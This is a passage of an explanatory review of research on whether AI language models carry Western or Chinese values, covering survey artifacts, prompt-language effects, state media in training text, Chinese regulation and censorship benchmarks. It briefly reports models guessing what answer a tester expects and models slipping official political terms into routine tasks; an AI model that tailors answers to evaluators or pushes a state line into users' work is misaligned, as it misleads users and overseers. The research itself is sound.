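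This is a stronger objection to ranking models than to the finding of a shared Western lean, because noise larger than the spread between models means only that a question can't be used to tell one model from another. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including the four Chinese ones, landed in the half of the map associated with self-expression, as OpenAI's models had in Tao and colleagues' study. However, Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, and they point out that even a perfectly repeatable answer may not measure culture.

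Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for one particular distortion, called response bias. This is a tendency to choose one end of a scale whatever the question. Good personality tests guard against it by including reversed items. A nervous person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". From the average answers to the two kinds of item, the researchers calculated:

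trait = midpoint + (normal items − reversed items) ÷ 2

bias = (normal items + reversed items) ÷ 2 − midpoint

Suppose a test measures nervousness on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. A person who averages 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. It would look nervous if the test had only the normal items and calm if it had only the reversed ones.

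Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The bias was even larger in tests of attitudes to risk. The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, averaged about half as much bias as the open-weight ones, but still more than people.

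The researchers did not test cultural values, and response bias would affect some studies of those values more than others. If ERNIE tends to give high ratings to everything, that could explain why it rated both excitement and calm as more desirable than GPT-4o did. Haslett and colleagues largely avoided this problem by standardising the ratings, but standardising can't recover differences lost when a model gives most items the top rating.

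Survey answers may also fail to predict what a model writes for its users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, ranked ten values for each of eight open-weight models, once from standard questionnaires and once from how likely the model was to express each value when replying to real requests for advice, opinions and ideas. Two questionnaires had an average correlation of .74 with each other, but only about .3 with the replies.

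The match between questionnaire results and replies also varied greatly within one company's models. For one questionnaire, the correlation was .72 for Qwen2.5-72B and -.08 for a smaller Qwen3 model. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire items make it obvious what they are measuring, so a model can give the answer its training favours. An ordinary request for advice offers fewer clues. If their result holds for moral surveys, a model's American-looking or Chinese-looking survey profile is weak evidence that its advice will show the same values.

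### The constant in Hofstede's formula

Studies that use Hofstede's questionnaire have a further problem. The formula for each scale contains a constant, C, that the researcher chooses. For power distance it is:

power distance = 35 × (m7 − m2) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Each m is the average answer, from 1 to 5, to the question with that number. Question 20, for instance, asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. Nobody has reported the constants behind the published country scores, so the distance between a model's score and a country's score has no definite value, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté pointed out and Asseri and Asseri (2026) explain in *Calibrated to Whom?* The questionnaire's manual warns that new scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

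In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, DeepSeek-V3.1's answers give a power-distance score of 23.5 without a constant. Hofstede's scores are 40 for the United States and 80 for China.

| Constant | DeepSeek-V3.1's score | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.6 | 80.1 | 40.1 | 0.1 |
| 36.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 16.6 (used in the study) | 40.1 | 0.1 | 39.9 |

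The model's answers are the same in every row, but changing the constant from 56.6 to 16.6 moves it from almost exactly China's position to almost exactly that of the United States.

The study's researchers chose their constants to centre each scale on 50, so the centre depends on which models and personas they included. Their power-distance scores ran from -1.6 to 101.6, and the extremes came from models playing people of particular countries. If they had centred the scale on the eight models without a national persona, the constant would have been about 26 and DeepSeek-V3.1 would have scored about 50, which is still closer to the United States than to China, but by a much smaller margin.

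Changing one constant to 56.6 wouldn't overturn the study's overall result either. DeepSeek-V3.1 would still be closer to the United States, at a total distance of 92 points (up from 52), than to China, at 218 (down from 258). But there are six constants, and a researcher free to choose all of them could place any one model exactly on any country.

This objection weakens evidence on both sides of the third premise. It undermines the finding that DeepSeek's models are far from China, which counts against the premise, but also findings that support it. The debate study converted its scores from a scale of -2 to 2 to a scale of 0 to 100 and plotted them beside Hofstede's national scores, but nothing shows that a neutral answer to a debate statement corresponds to 50 on Hofstede's scale. The "cultural gene" study's claim that GPT-4 matches the United States and ERNIE Bot matches China also depends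 on how close the models' scores are to Hofstede's.

Adding the same constant to every model's score doesn't change the differences between models. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, the two DeepSeek models averaged about 12 points lower on power distance than the five American models, although Hofstede's score for China is 40 points higher than the American one. On individualism, the DeepSeek models averaged 38 points higher, although China scores 71 points lower. Both differences are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if models shared the values of their makers' country. They are still weak evidence about Chinese models in general, because they involve only one Chinese company and the American models ranged from 14 to 67 on power distance.

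Asseri and Asseri avoid the constants in a similar way, by comparing a model only with itself. They tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They asked it to answer as various Saudi and American people, and then with no persona. In English, its answers without a persona were 62 points from the average of its American personas and 111 from the average of its Saudi ones. JEV's answers without a persona were therefore closer to its own portrayal of Americans, which may be inaccurate.

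Haslett and colleagues asked people and models the same questions on the same scales, so their comparison needs no constant. That makes it the best evidence so far on the third premise, and it counts against the premise for moral values. But they used only one wording of the instructions in each language. Repeating the surveys with rewordings like those Nguyen and Ahmad used would show whether the small difference of .03 between Chinese and American models is real.

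## How the language of the question changes the answer

Unlike Haslett and colleagues, many researchers who compare Western and Eastern models question each model in only one language. They therefore can't test the fourth premise, that a model resembles the people of its home culture whatever the language of the question.

### One model in two languages

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave the same psychological tests to GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 in both English and Chinese. They ran each test 100 times per language and reset the model between runs.

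Some tests measured whether the answers put the individual or the group first. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". They also chose between pairs of overlapping circles to represent how close a person is to family, friends or colleagues. Other tests measured the contrast that Nisbett and colleagues had drawn between analytic and holistic thinking. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the tasks and the results:

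| Test | What the model had to do | Answers in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | Choose how far the circles for a person and an associate overlap | More overlap |
| Causes of behaviour | Rate how far personality or circumstances explain what someone did | More weight on circumstances |
| Logic | Judge a valid argument with an implausible conclusion, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants | More rejections |
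| Change | Estimate the chance that two fighting kindergarteners will become lovers as adults | Higher estimates |

Two of the researchers told Dolan that the differences were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. The language also affected practical advice. When the researchers asked GPT to choose a slogan for an insurance company, it tended to choose one about the customer's own peace of mind when asked in English and one about the family's future when asked in Chinese.

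ERNIE shifted in the same direction as GPT, so the effect was not limited to an American model. The "cultural gene" study does not state its prompt language. If GPT-4 was prompted in English and ERNIE Bot in Chinese, language could account for part of the gap between them.

The shift doesn't show that either model, when asked in Chinese, answers as Chinese people would. A model's answers can become more interdependent and still be closer to those of people in English-speaking countries, as ERNIE Bot's were on one of the surveys that Wang and colleagues gave it in Chinese.

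### Does the shift appear in other models?

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that two models and between 4 and 12 items per test are too few to support a general conclusion. They tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, with 30 to 60 items in each of four main experiments. The language of the question had no significant overall effect in any experiment. Some models did answer differently depending on the language, including GPT-4.1 in two experiments and ERNIE 4.5 in one, but none did so consistently.

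Sun and Wang's experiments differ from those of Lu and colleagues in ways that could hide an effect. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an average Chinese person, whichever language the question was in. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made GPT's English answers closely resemble its Chinese ones, so this experiment was unlikely to find much difference between the languages.

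The circles test is a fairer comparison because Sun and Wang used the original pictures. Only ERNIE's choices differed between languages. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish the critique. Lu and colleagues probably found a real shift in the two versions they tested, but there is little reason to expect it in every model.

*Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 *Royal Society Open Science* study of five models, also suggests that language affects models differently. It measured openness, a personality trait that involves curiosity and interest in new experiences. Changing the language moved the scores of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in opposite directions. If each language brought out one culture's typical personality in every model, the two scores should have moved the same way.

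Translation can also create a difference unrelated to culture. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared how seven models rated humans and AI on qualities such as creativity. In English, the models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI, but in Chinese they rated the two about equally. Translating the Chinese wording back into English showed that it referred to consideration for others rather than sensitivity to emotions, so the models had answered two different questions. Wording does not explain every difference, though. The models rated humans higher than AI on intrinsic worth in both languages, but by more in English, even though the back-translation showed that the Chinese and English wordings were equivalent.

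### State-controlled media in the training text

The strongest evidence that language matters concerns answers to political questions. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how a government's control of its media can affect models through their training text. The first five concern China. They collected about 730,000 items of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects. Most were newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts. The others came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

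They first searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set drawn from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared enough five-word sequences with the collection to suggest copying. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had reached the training set through other websites.

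Waight and colleagues point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Other sites also copy Wikipedia's text, so the fairer comparison is the ratio of 12 that the researchers found when they searched for copied Wikipedia text in a similar way.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data, though this doesn't show that they affected the opinions the models express.

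The third study tested that effect experimentally. The researchers took Llama 2, a small Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and further pretrained copies of it, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary documents from CulturaX. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but a weaker one.

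After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered "Is China an autocracy?" by saying that China was a democratic country. The original model had called it an autocracy, and so did the copy trained on the same number of ordinary documents. The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese they were written in.

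The experiment shows that scripted news can cause a model to favour the Chinese government, but it reveals less about how much such news has influenced commercial models. The researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, and models tend to be influenced most by the text they were trained on last. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of words of other text.

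In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language the model had used. On questions about China, nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China in 75% of comparisons. On other subjects the figure was 53%, close to chance. With language models as judges, the figures for questions about China were 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

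The fifth study repeated this test with questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and the result was similar.

The questions in these two studies were the same except for their language, so the language caused the difference in the answers. The studies don't show why. State media may be the reason, but Chinese people writing independently of the state may also be more positive about China than people writing in English.

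The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so its government's media policy could plausibly affect much of the text in that language. In countries with little media freedom, GPT and Claude models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with the most media freedom, using the local language made little difference or made the answers slightly less favourable.

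This result is a correlation. Countries with free and controlled media also differ in wealth, region and the amount of text they put online, any of which could affect the answers. The researchers ruled out the possibility that models are just more positive in some languages, because the pattern did not hold when they used the same languages to ask about the United States and China. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that media control best explains the results of all six. Their argument is persuasive for China, where they have an experiment and direct evidence from training data, but weaker for the other countries, where they have neither.

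### American models are affected too

All the commercial models in these six studies came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company has to follow Chinese censorship rules, but their models gave answers more favourable to Beijing when asked in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts this finding with a year of warnings from regulators and researchers about censorship in Chinese models. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, tested eleven chatbots, most of them American, and found that they repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English.

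A model's maker also affects its answers. In a separate comparison, Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. They later repeated their fourth study with nine current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Model Audit* reports that all nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The difference was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro because its English answers already praised China's political system, and judges chose its Chinese answer 59% of the time.

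*Cross-Model Audit* places each model in each language on a single scale, because the gap between languages alone would make DeepSeek V4 Pro appear nearly neutral. DeepSeek was the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model. At those odds, judges would prefer its answer to an average one about 98% of the time.

The new results leave out questions that a model refused in either language. This matters most in the repeat of the 37-country study, because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 34% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5, according to *Cross-National Audit*. The repeat again found more favourable answers in the local language where the press is less free, but DeepSeek's results cover only two-thirds of the questions.

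### Language and stated nationality

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Chinese is probably Chinese, so the model may be adapting to the user's likely nationality rather than drawing on Chinese text. A researcher has to vary the language and the user's stated country independently to separate the two explanations.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, did this with ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice to users from ten countries. Some of the questions included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). These are the average scores for the three models, with the last column covering every country except the United States:

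| Wording of the question | China | India | Japan | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 3.95 | 3.15 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| Local language, country named | 3.50 | 2.93 | 3.63 | 3.74 |
| English, country named | 3.50 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.71 |

Naming the country lowered the average score by 0.20 when the language stayed the same. Changing the language but not the country lowered or raised it by only 0.03. Once the user had named China, the language made no difference.

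The average hides differences between the models. When the prompt named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice was 0.09 points more individualist, but that difference was not statistically significant. All three models are American, yet they responded differently to language. But the evidence that Claude and Gemini changed in opposite directions is weak, because neither change would be significant after the usual correction for running three tests. The study also used only ten dilemmas, which Jeripity Venkata translated by machine.

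The audit's comparison with local people is less reliable. Jeripity Venkata reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than people's own values. But the scores for those values put Nigeria at the very bottom of the scale on divorce, supposedly because its national average was the lowest possible, which would require every Nigerian in the survey to have given the same answer. The comparison of languages doesn't have this problem, because it compares the models' advice with other advice from the same models.

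Writing a prompt in Chinese can have the opposite effect to setting it in China. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a description of someone's symptoms and varied both its language and the country where the people in it lived. The model's average rating for depression was slightly higher in English (68.2) than in Chinese (66.7), but it was also higher when the people lived in China (68.6) than in the United States (66.3).

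The model was more willing to recommend a therapist in English (81.2) than in Chinese (72.3), while the setting made no significant difference. The language therefore cannot have served only as a clue to nationality. Someone in Shanghai may get different advice depending on whether they ask in English or Chinese.

### A crisis game in English and Turkish

In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play out an invented maritime dispute based on the one between Greece and Turkey, with each model representing a country or institution. They played ten games in English and ten in Turkish, of five rounds each. GPT-4o scored their public statements for threats and ultimatums, from 0 (cooperative) to 1 (highly coercive).

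| Model | Country of maker | Part modelled on | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | United States | Greece | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | United States | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | United States | Turkey | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | France | France and the EU | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | An international institution | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | China | Russia | 0.45 | 0.39 |

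In Turkish, Llama became more threatening and Gemini became much less threatening, although both are American. Mehmetcik concludes that the effect of language depends on how developers train each model and isn't a property of Western models as a group. The pooled score for Western models rose only from 0.66 to 0.69, but that calculation left out Gemini. With Gemini included, the score would instead fall from 0.62 to 0.56.

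Each model always played the same role in the game, which makes the causes hard to identify. Llama's rise could reflect hostile Turkish writing about Greece, which would have made any model in that role more aggressive. Mehmetcik counters that the same reasoning would imply more coercive statements from Mistral, which represented France and the EU, but Mistral didn't make more. Only repeating the game with the models' roles swapped could show which explanation is right.

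The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. Mehmetcik describes the changes for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 as significant after correcting for twelve tests, but the published p-values clearly support this only for Llama. DeepSeek-R1's p-value is 0.006, above the corrected threshold of 0.005.

Switching to Turkish had greatly increased GPT-5.5's threats in an earlier version of the game, but it barely changed GPT-4o's. The paper attributes this difference to improvements OpenAI made between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is the older model. The game's design also differed between the two versions, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's newer models are more sensitive to language.

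### Is language part of what makes a model Eastern?

Defenders of national labels can accept that language changes the answers but argue that a model's usual language is part of its cultural setting. People presumably use ERNIE Bot mostly in Chinese, and Baidu trains it with those users in mind. Asking it questions in English would test behavior that few of its users see. Mehmetcik points out that a language can't easily be separated from the text people have written in it. If Chinese text makes ERNIE's Chinese answers more interdependent, that may be what someone means by calling it Eastern-centric.

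This is a good reason to test a model in the language its users speak. In the earlier invented example, if people use model A in English and model B in Chinese, the gap of 1.6 correctly describes the difference in the answers they receive. But half of that gap comes from the language, so the models don't account for all of it.

The defence also makes the labels less stable. If language is part of the setting, ChatGPT becomes partly Chinese when someone uses it in Chinese, and calling it Western-centric would be accurate only for some of its conversations. Plenty of people use it in Chinese. Waight and colleagues found many Chinese-language political requests in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and half of those they sampled asked for text such as school essays or work documents.

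A language also doesn't always belong to one country. People in Taiwan write in traditional Chinese, and in the Llama experiment, news scripted in Beijing affected answers in traditional Chinese too. Models that people use in many languages are even harder to label as Western or Eastern. Developers have adapted Alibaba's Qwen for speakers of Thai, Tamil and Burmese, and there is no more reason to judge Qwen's values by its answers in any of these languages than by its answers in Chinese or English.

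## Political answers, censorship and national law

The best evidence for national labels comes from political questions. Chinese and American models give similar answers to moral surveys, but on subjects such as Tiananmen Square or the status of Taiwan, the maker's country is a good guide to the answer. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (October 2026), Ozerov ranked 25 models for Vals AI, a company that tests language models, by how far their answers favoured the Chinese government. Ten of the models were Chinese. In the 150 possible pairings of a Chinese model with one of the other 15, the Chinese model ranked as more pro-China 142 times.

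National law gives a reason to expect this pattern, because a Chinese regulator decides whether a company's chatbot may open to the public.

### What Chinese law requires of a developer

In July 2023 several Chinese ministries and agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The same article bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, as the law firm Sidley (2023) explained. According to The Decoder, an earlier draft would have put every model through a government safety review and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version limits the review to organisations that serve the public, and calls for companies to take effective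 measures rather than guarantee results.

The measures don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. As written, they don't require Alibaba to censor the copy of Qwen that a programmer in Lisbon downloads. But a company that wants to offer a chatbot in China has to train a model that complies, and publishing that model is cheaper than training a second one for users abroad.

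To show developers how to comply, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical standard in February 2024. A national standard along similar lines took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates core socialist values, and sets numerical targets:

| What the target covers | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Training text | Reject a source if over 5% of it is illegal or harmful |
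| Answers | At least 90% of sampled answers to the test questions must be acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuse at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history | Refuse no more than 5% of a sample |
| Filtering | Keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords |

The limit on refusals means a developer can't comply just by making its model refuse all political questions. It also has to train the model to give acceptable answers.

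The rules therefore affect every stage of production, but probably not equally. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, describes two main controls. To register a model with the internet regulator, developers must fine-tune it to fit core socialist values and the government's standard of political correctness. A keyword filter then catches sensitive names and topics in users' questions and the model's answers.

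*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites a study that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the model's weights as well as the company's online service. Perplexity therefore had to retrain the model to make R1 1776. The same paper describes how Pan and Xu compared nine models on 145 political questions and attributed the Chinese models' refusals, short answers and inaccuracies to the 2023 measures and the enforcement campaigns that followed. Their explanation is plausible, but a comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of a law, since the companies also differ in their training text and customers.

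### The American rule on neutrality

The United States also has a rule about political content in models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts. Michael Kratsios used the order's language when he warned that distillation could remove guardrails for neutral answers.

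This rule has much less reach and force than China's, which requires a developer to satisfy the regulator before opening its service to anyone. The federal rule covers only what the government buys, so a company that ignores it can still sell the same model to everyone else. A vendor can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. A vendor that fails to comply may lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

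The American order could still affect the answers ordinary users get, because a company that wants federal contracts may not want to maintain a separate model for the public. The order also shows how hard it is to require neutrality without taking a side, since it calls diversity a dogma and many Americans would disagree.

### Sixty issues, two languages and four models

A model's origin could affect its answers through national law or through the language in which people usually question it. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) varied both origin and language. They collected 13,374 news articles, about half of them American articles about China and the rest Chinese articles about the United States. They grouped the articles by topic with clustering software, then chose 30 issues for each country. The Chinese issues included Xi Jinping's approach to governance and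 the treatment of Uyghurs, and the American ones included gun violence and the plan to annex Greenland.

The researchers inserted each of the 60 issues into 100 writing requests based on what real users ask for, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this came to 36,000 prompts for each model. Two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3) answered them all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into six categories, five ranging from wholly favourable to wholly critical and one for refusals. On 500 answers that people had also sorted, Gemini scored 0.81 on F1, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when every label matches.

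| Model | Wholly favourable on Chinese issues: English | Chinese | Mostly or wholly critical on US issues: English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

On Chinese issues, the language of the request made a large difference to every model's answers. When the request was in Chinese, the share of wholly favourable answers rose from 10.9% to 30.2% for DeepSeek and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama. GPT-4o-mini was wholly favourable twice as often in Chinese as DeepSeek was in English. In English, 34% of DeepSeek's answers and 33% of GPT-4o-mini's were mostly or wholly critical.

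On American issues, the maker mattered more. Switching to Chinese made both Chinese models much more critical and both American ones slightly less so.

Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and model origin using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of answers differ in their shares of the six categories and is 0 when the shares are identical. It averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so language had the larger effect overall, by about a fifth. For comparison, DeepSeek's shift on Chinese issues is about 0.08 on a version of the measure with a maximum of 1. Language had the larger effect on answers about Xi's governance and China's handling of COVID-19, while origin had the larger effect on answers about US influence in Latin America and US economic policy.

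Two models from each country are too few to establish what American or Chinese models do in general. Lim and Röttger call their findings on origin descriptive because they could not separate the effect of origin from that of differences in training. Some of the "American" issues concern China at least as much, such as Chinese cooperation with Russia against the United States, so a favourable answer isn't always pro-American. But the models' origin had an effect even when the language was the same, as in Waight and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o.

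### How far Chinese models differ from one another

Vals AI's test covers far more models but concerns only China. Ozerov asked the models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and scored each answer from -1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), with mixed answers at 0. Ozerov counted an answer as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government positively by the standards of Western liberal democracy, or sided with government authority on a question about what should happen.

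Six of the ten Chinese models took the first six places, led by DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, and the other four were scattered further down. A South Korean model, Solar Pro 4, ranked above all four, and one of them, MiMo V2.6 Pro from the phone maker Xiaomi, also ranked below Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited the United Nations and human rights organisations. Developers evidently have some discretion under the law, or they apply it unevenly.

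Chinese models' answers were also more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and the differences between languages were much larger than for American models. Ozerov suspected that models treat the language as a clue to where they are being used, so he gave models, including the American GPT-6 Luna, a system prompt placing them inside a company in a particular country. Naming the United States generally made the answers less pro-China, and naming mainland China made some models' answers more pro-China.

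The lean also typically weakened when he ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, which lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, even when the software was DeepSeek's own. The reason is unclear, but developers may have trained political answers mainly in ordinary chats, so that the training has less effect in other settings. Results from ordinary chats may overstate the problem for a company that uses a Chinese model to write code. The problem remains, however, because some models inserted official terms for Taiwan into routine work, as did OpenAI's newest image model.

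With yes-or-no answers, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and models reasoned more often about what answer the tester expected. Such a ranking is therefore specific to its questions and format, as are the survey results on moral values.

Some models derived from Qwen leaned less towards China than the original, although the lean sometimes reappeared. The market for such models is growing. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported research showing that Qwen, which users have downloaded more than three billion times, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. American firms such as Airbnb and Uber use Qwen. Later that month, the company Interpretic AI published measurements of censorship in Qwen3.8-27B's Chinese answers and released a version with the censorship removed. The company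 has an interest in showing that the original was censored, because it released the uncensored version. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of Interpretic AI's figures by November 1, and no reply from the Qwen team.

### Refusals and official answers

A politically restricted model may refuse a question or answer it in the government's terms. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tried to measure both in September 2026 with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the test, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for the French model Mistral Small.

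DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. In Vals AI's test, DeepSeek's latest model also refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and frequently endorsed official positions instead. Official answers are easier than refusals to mistake for information, and the standard's limit on refusals gives developers a reason to prefer official answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, when asked to compare Chinese and Western democracy, all praised China's "whole-process people's democracy" as superior.

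When Aleph Alpha asked the Chinese models general questions unrelated to China, their answers were mostly balanced. One exception was Qwen 3.6's answer about censorship in the United States, which described the American situation fairly evenly but ended with a defence of China's approach to governing the internet. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, looked for this kind of spillover in answers about many countries. Jarvis AI reports phrases from Chinese diplomacy, such as non-interference in internal affairs, in answers about human rights and surveillance.

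Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies as an alternative to Chinese and other foreign models, so it benefits from results like these. It published its method and examples, which makes the test easier to check. Its most surprising result was that an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, followed the Chinese party line in 17% of answers. Aleph Alpha blames about 3,500 training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, which made up less than 0.04% of the 9.3 million examples Nvidia used at that stage of training. So few examples could have this effect if they were nearly the only ones about Chinese politics, but only retraining the model without them would show whether they caused it.

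*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) offers better evidence about the source of refusals. It gave ten models requests about political activity that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, another country or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when it took place in China. They also refused requests that would help people organise more often than requests that were only critical, even if the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. A general preference for harmony or deference can't easily explain why a model would help with a rally abroad but not a pro-government one in China, whereas a government that fears any gatherings it didn't organise would want models to make this distinction.

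### Exceptions to the rule of origin

Other studies find the same national pattern with different methods, and also find exceptions to it. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. It then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. The models were never asked for their own opinions, so this is closer to ordinary use than a survey is, but each model rated its own descriptions.

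American models answering in English gave more favorable answers about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese gave more favorable answers about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the developer, but models from different regions still differed when the researchers averaged across languages.

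Buyl and colleagues also found clear divisions within each country. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Baidu's model was more supportive than Alibaba's of China and Russia relative to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu trains its model for customers at home and Alibaba for users abroad. Both companies are subject to the same law, so the intended market probably explains some of the variation among models from the same country.

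In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Their study, *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), appeared in a Harvard Kennedy School journal. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi, and gave its highest place ratings to Taiwan and Japan. The French model Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

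DeepSeek is therefore more favourable to China than other models are, but in these ratings it did not favour China over the West. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model's general leanings came from Western text and that restrictions then raised its ratings of Xi. Consistent with this, its reasoning before one answer included a plan to acknowledge Xi's role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies".

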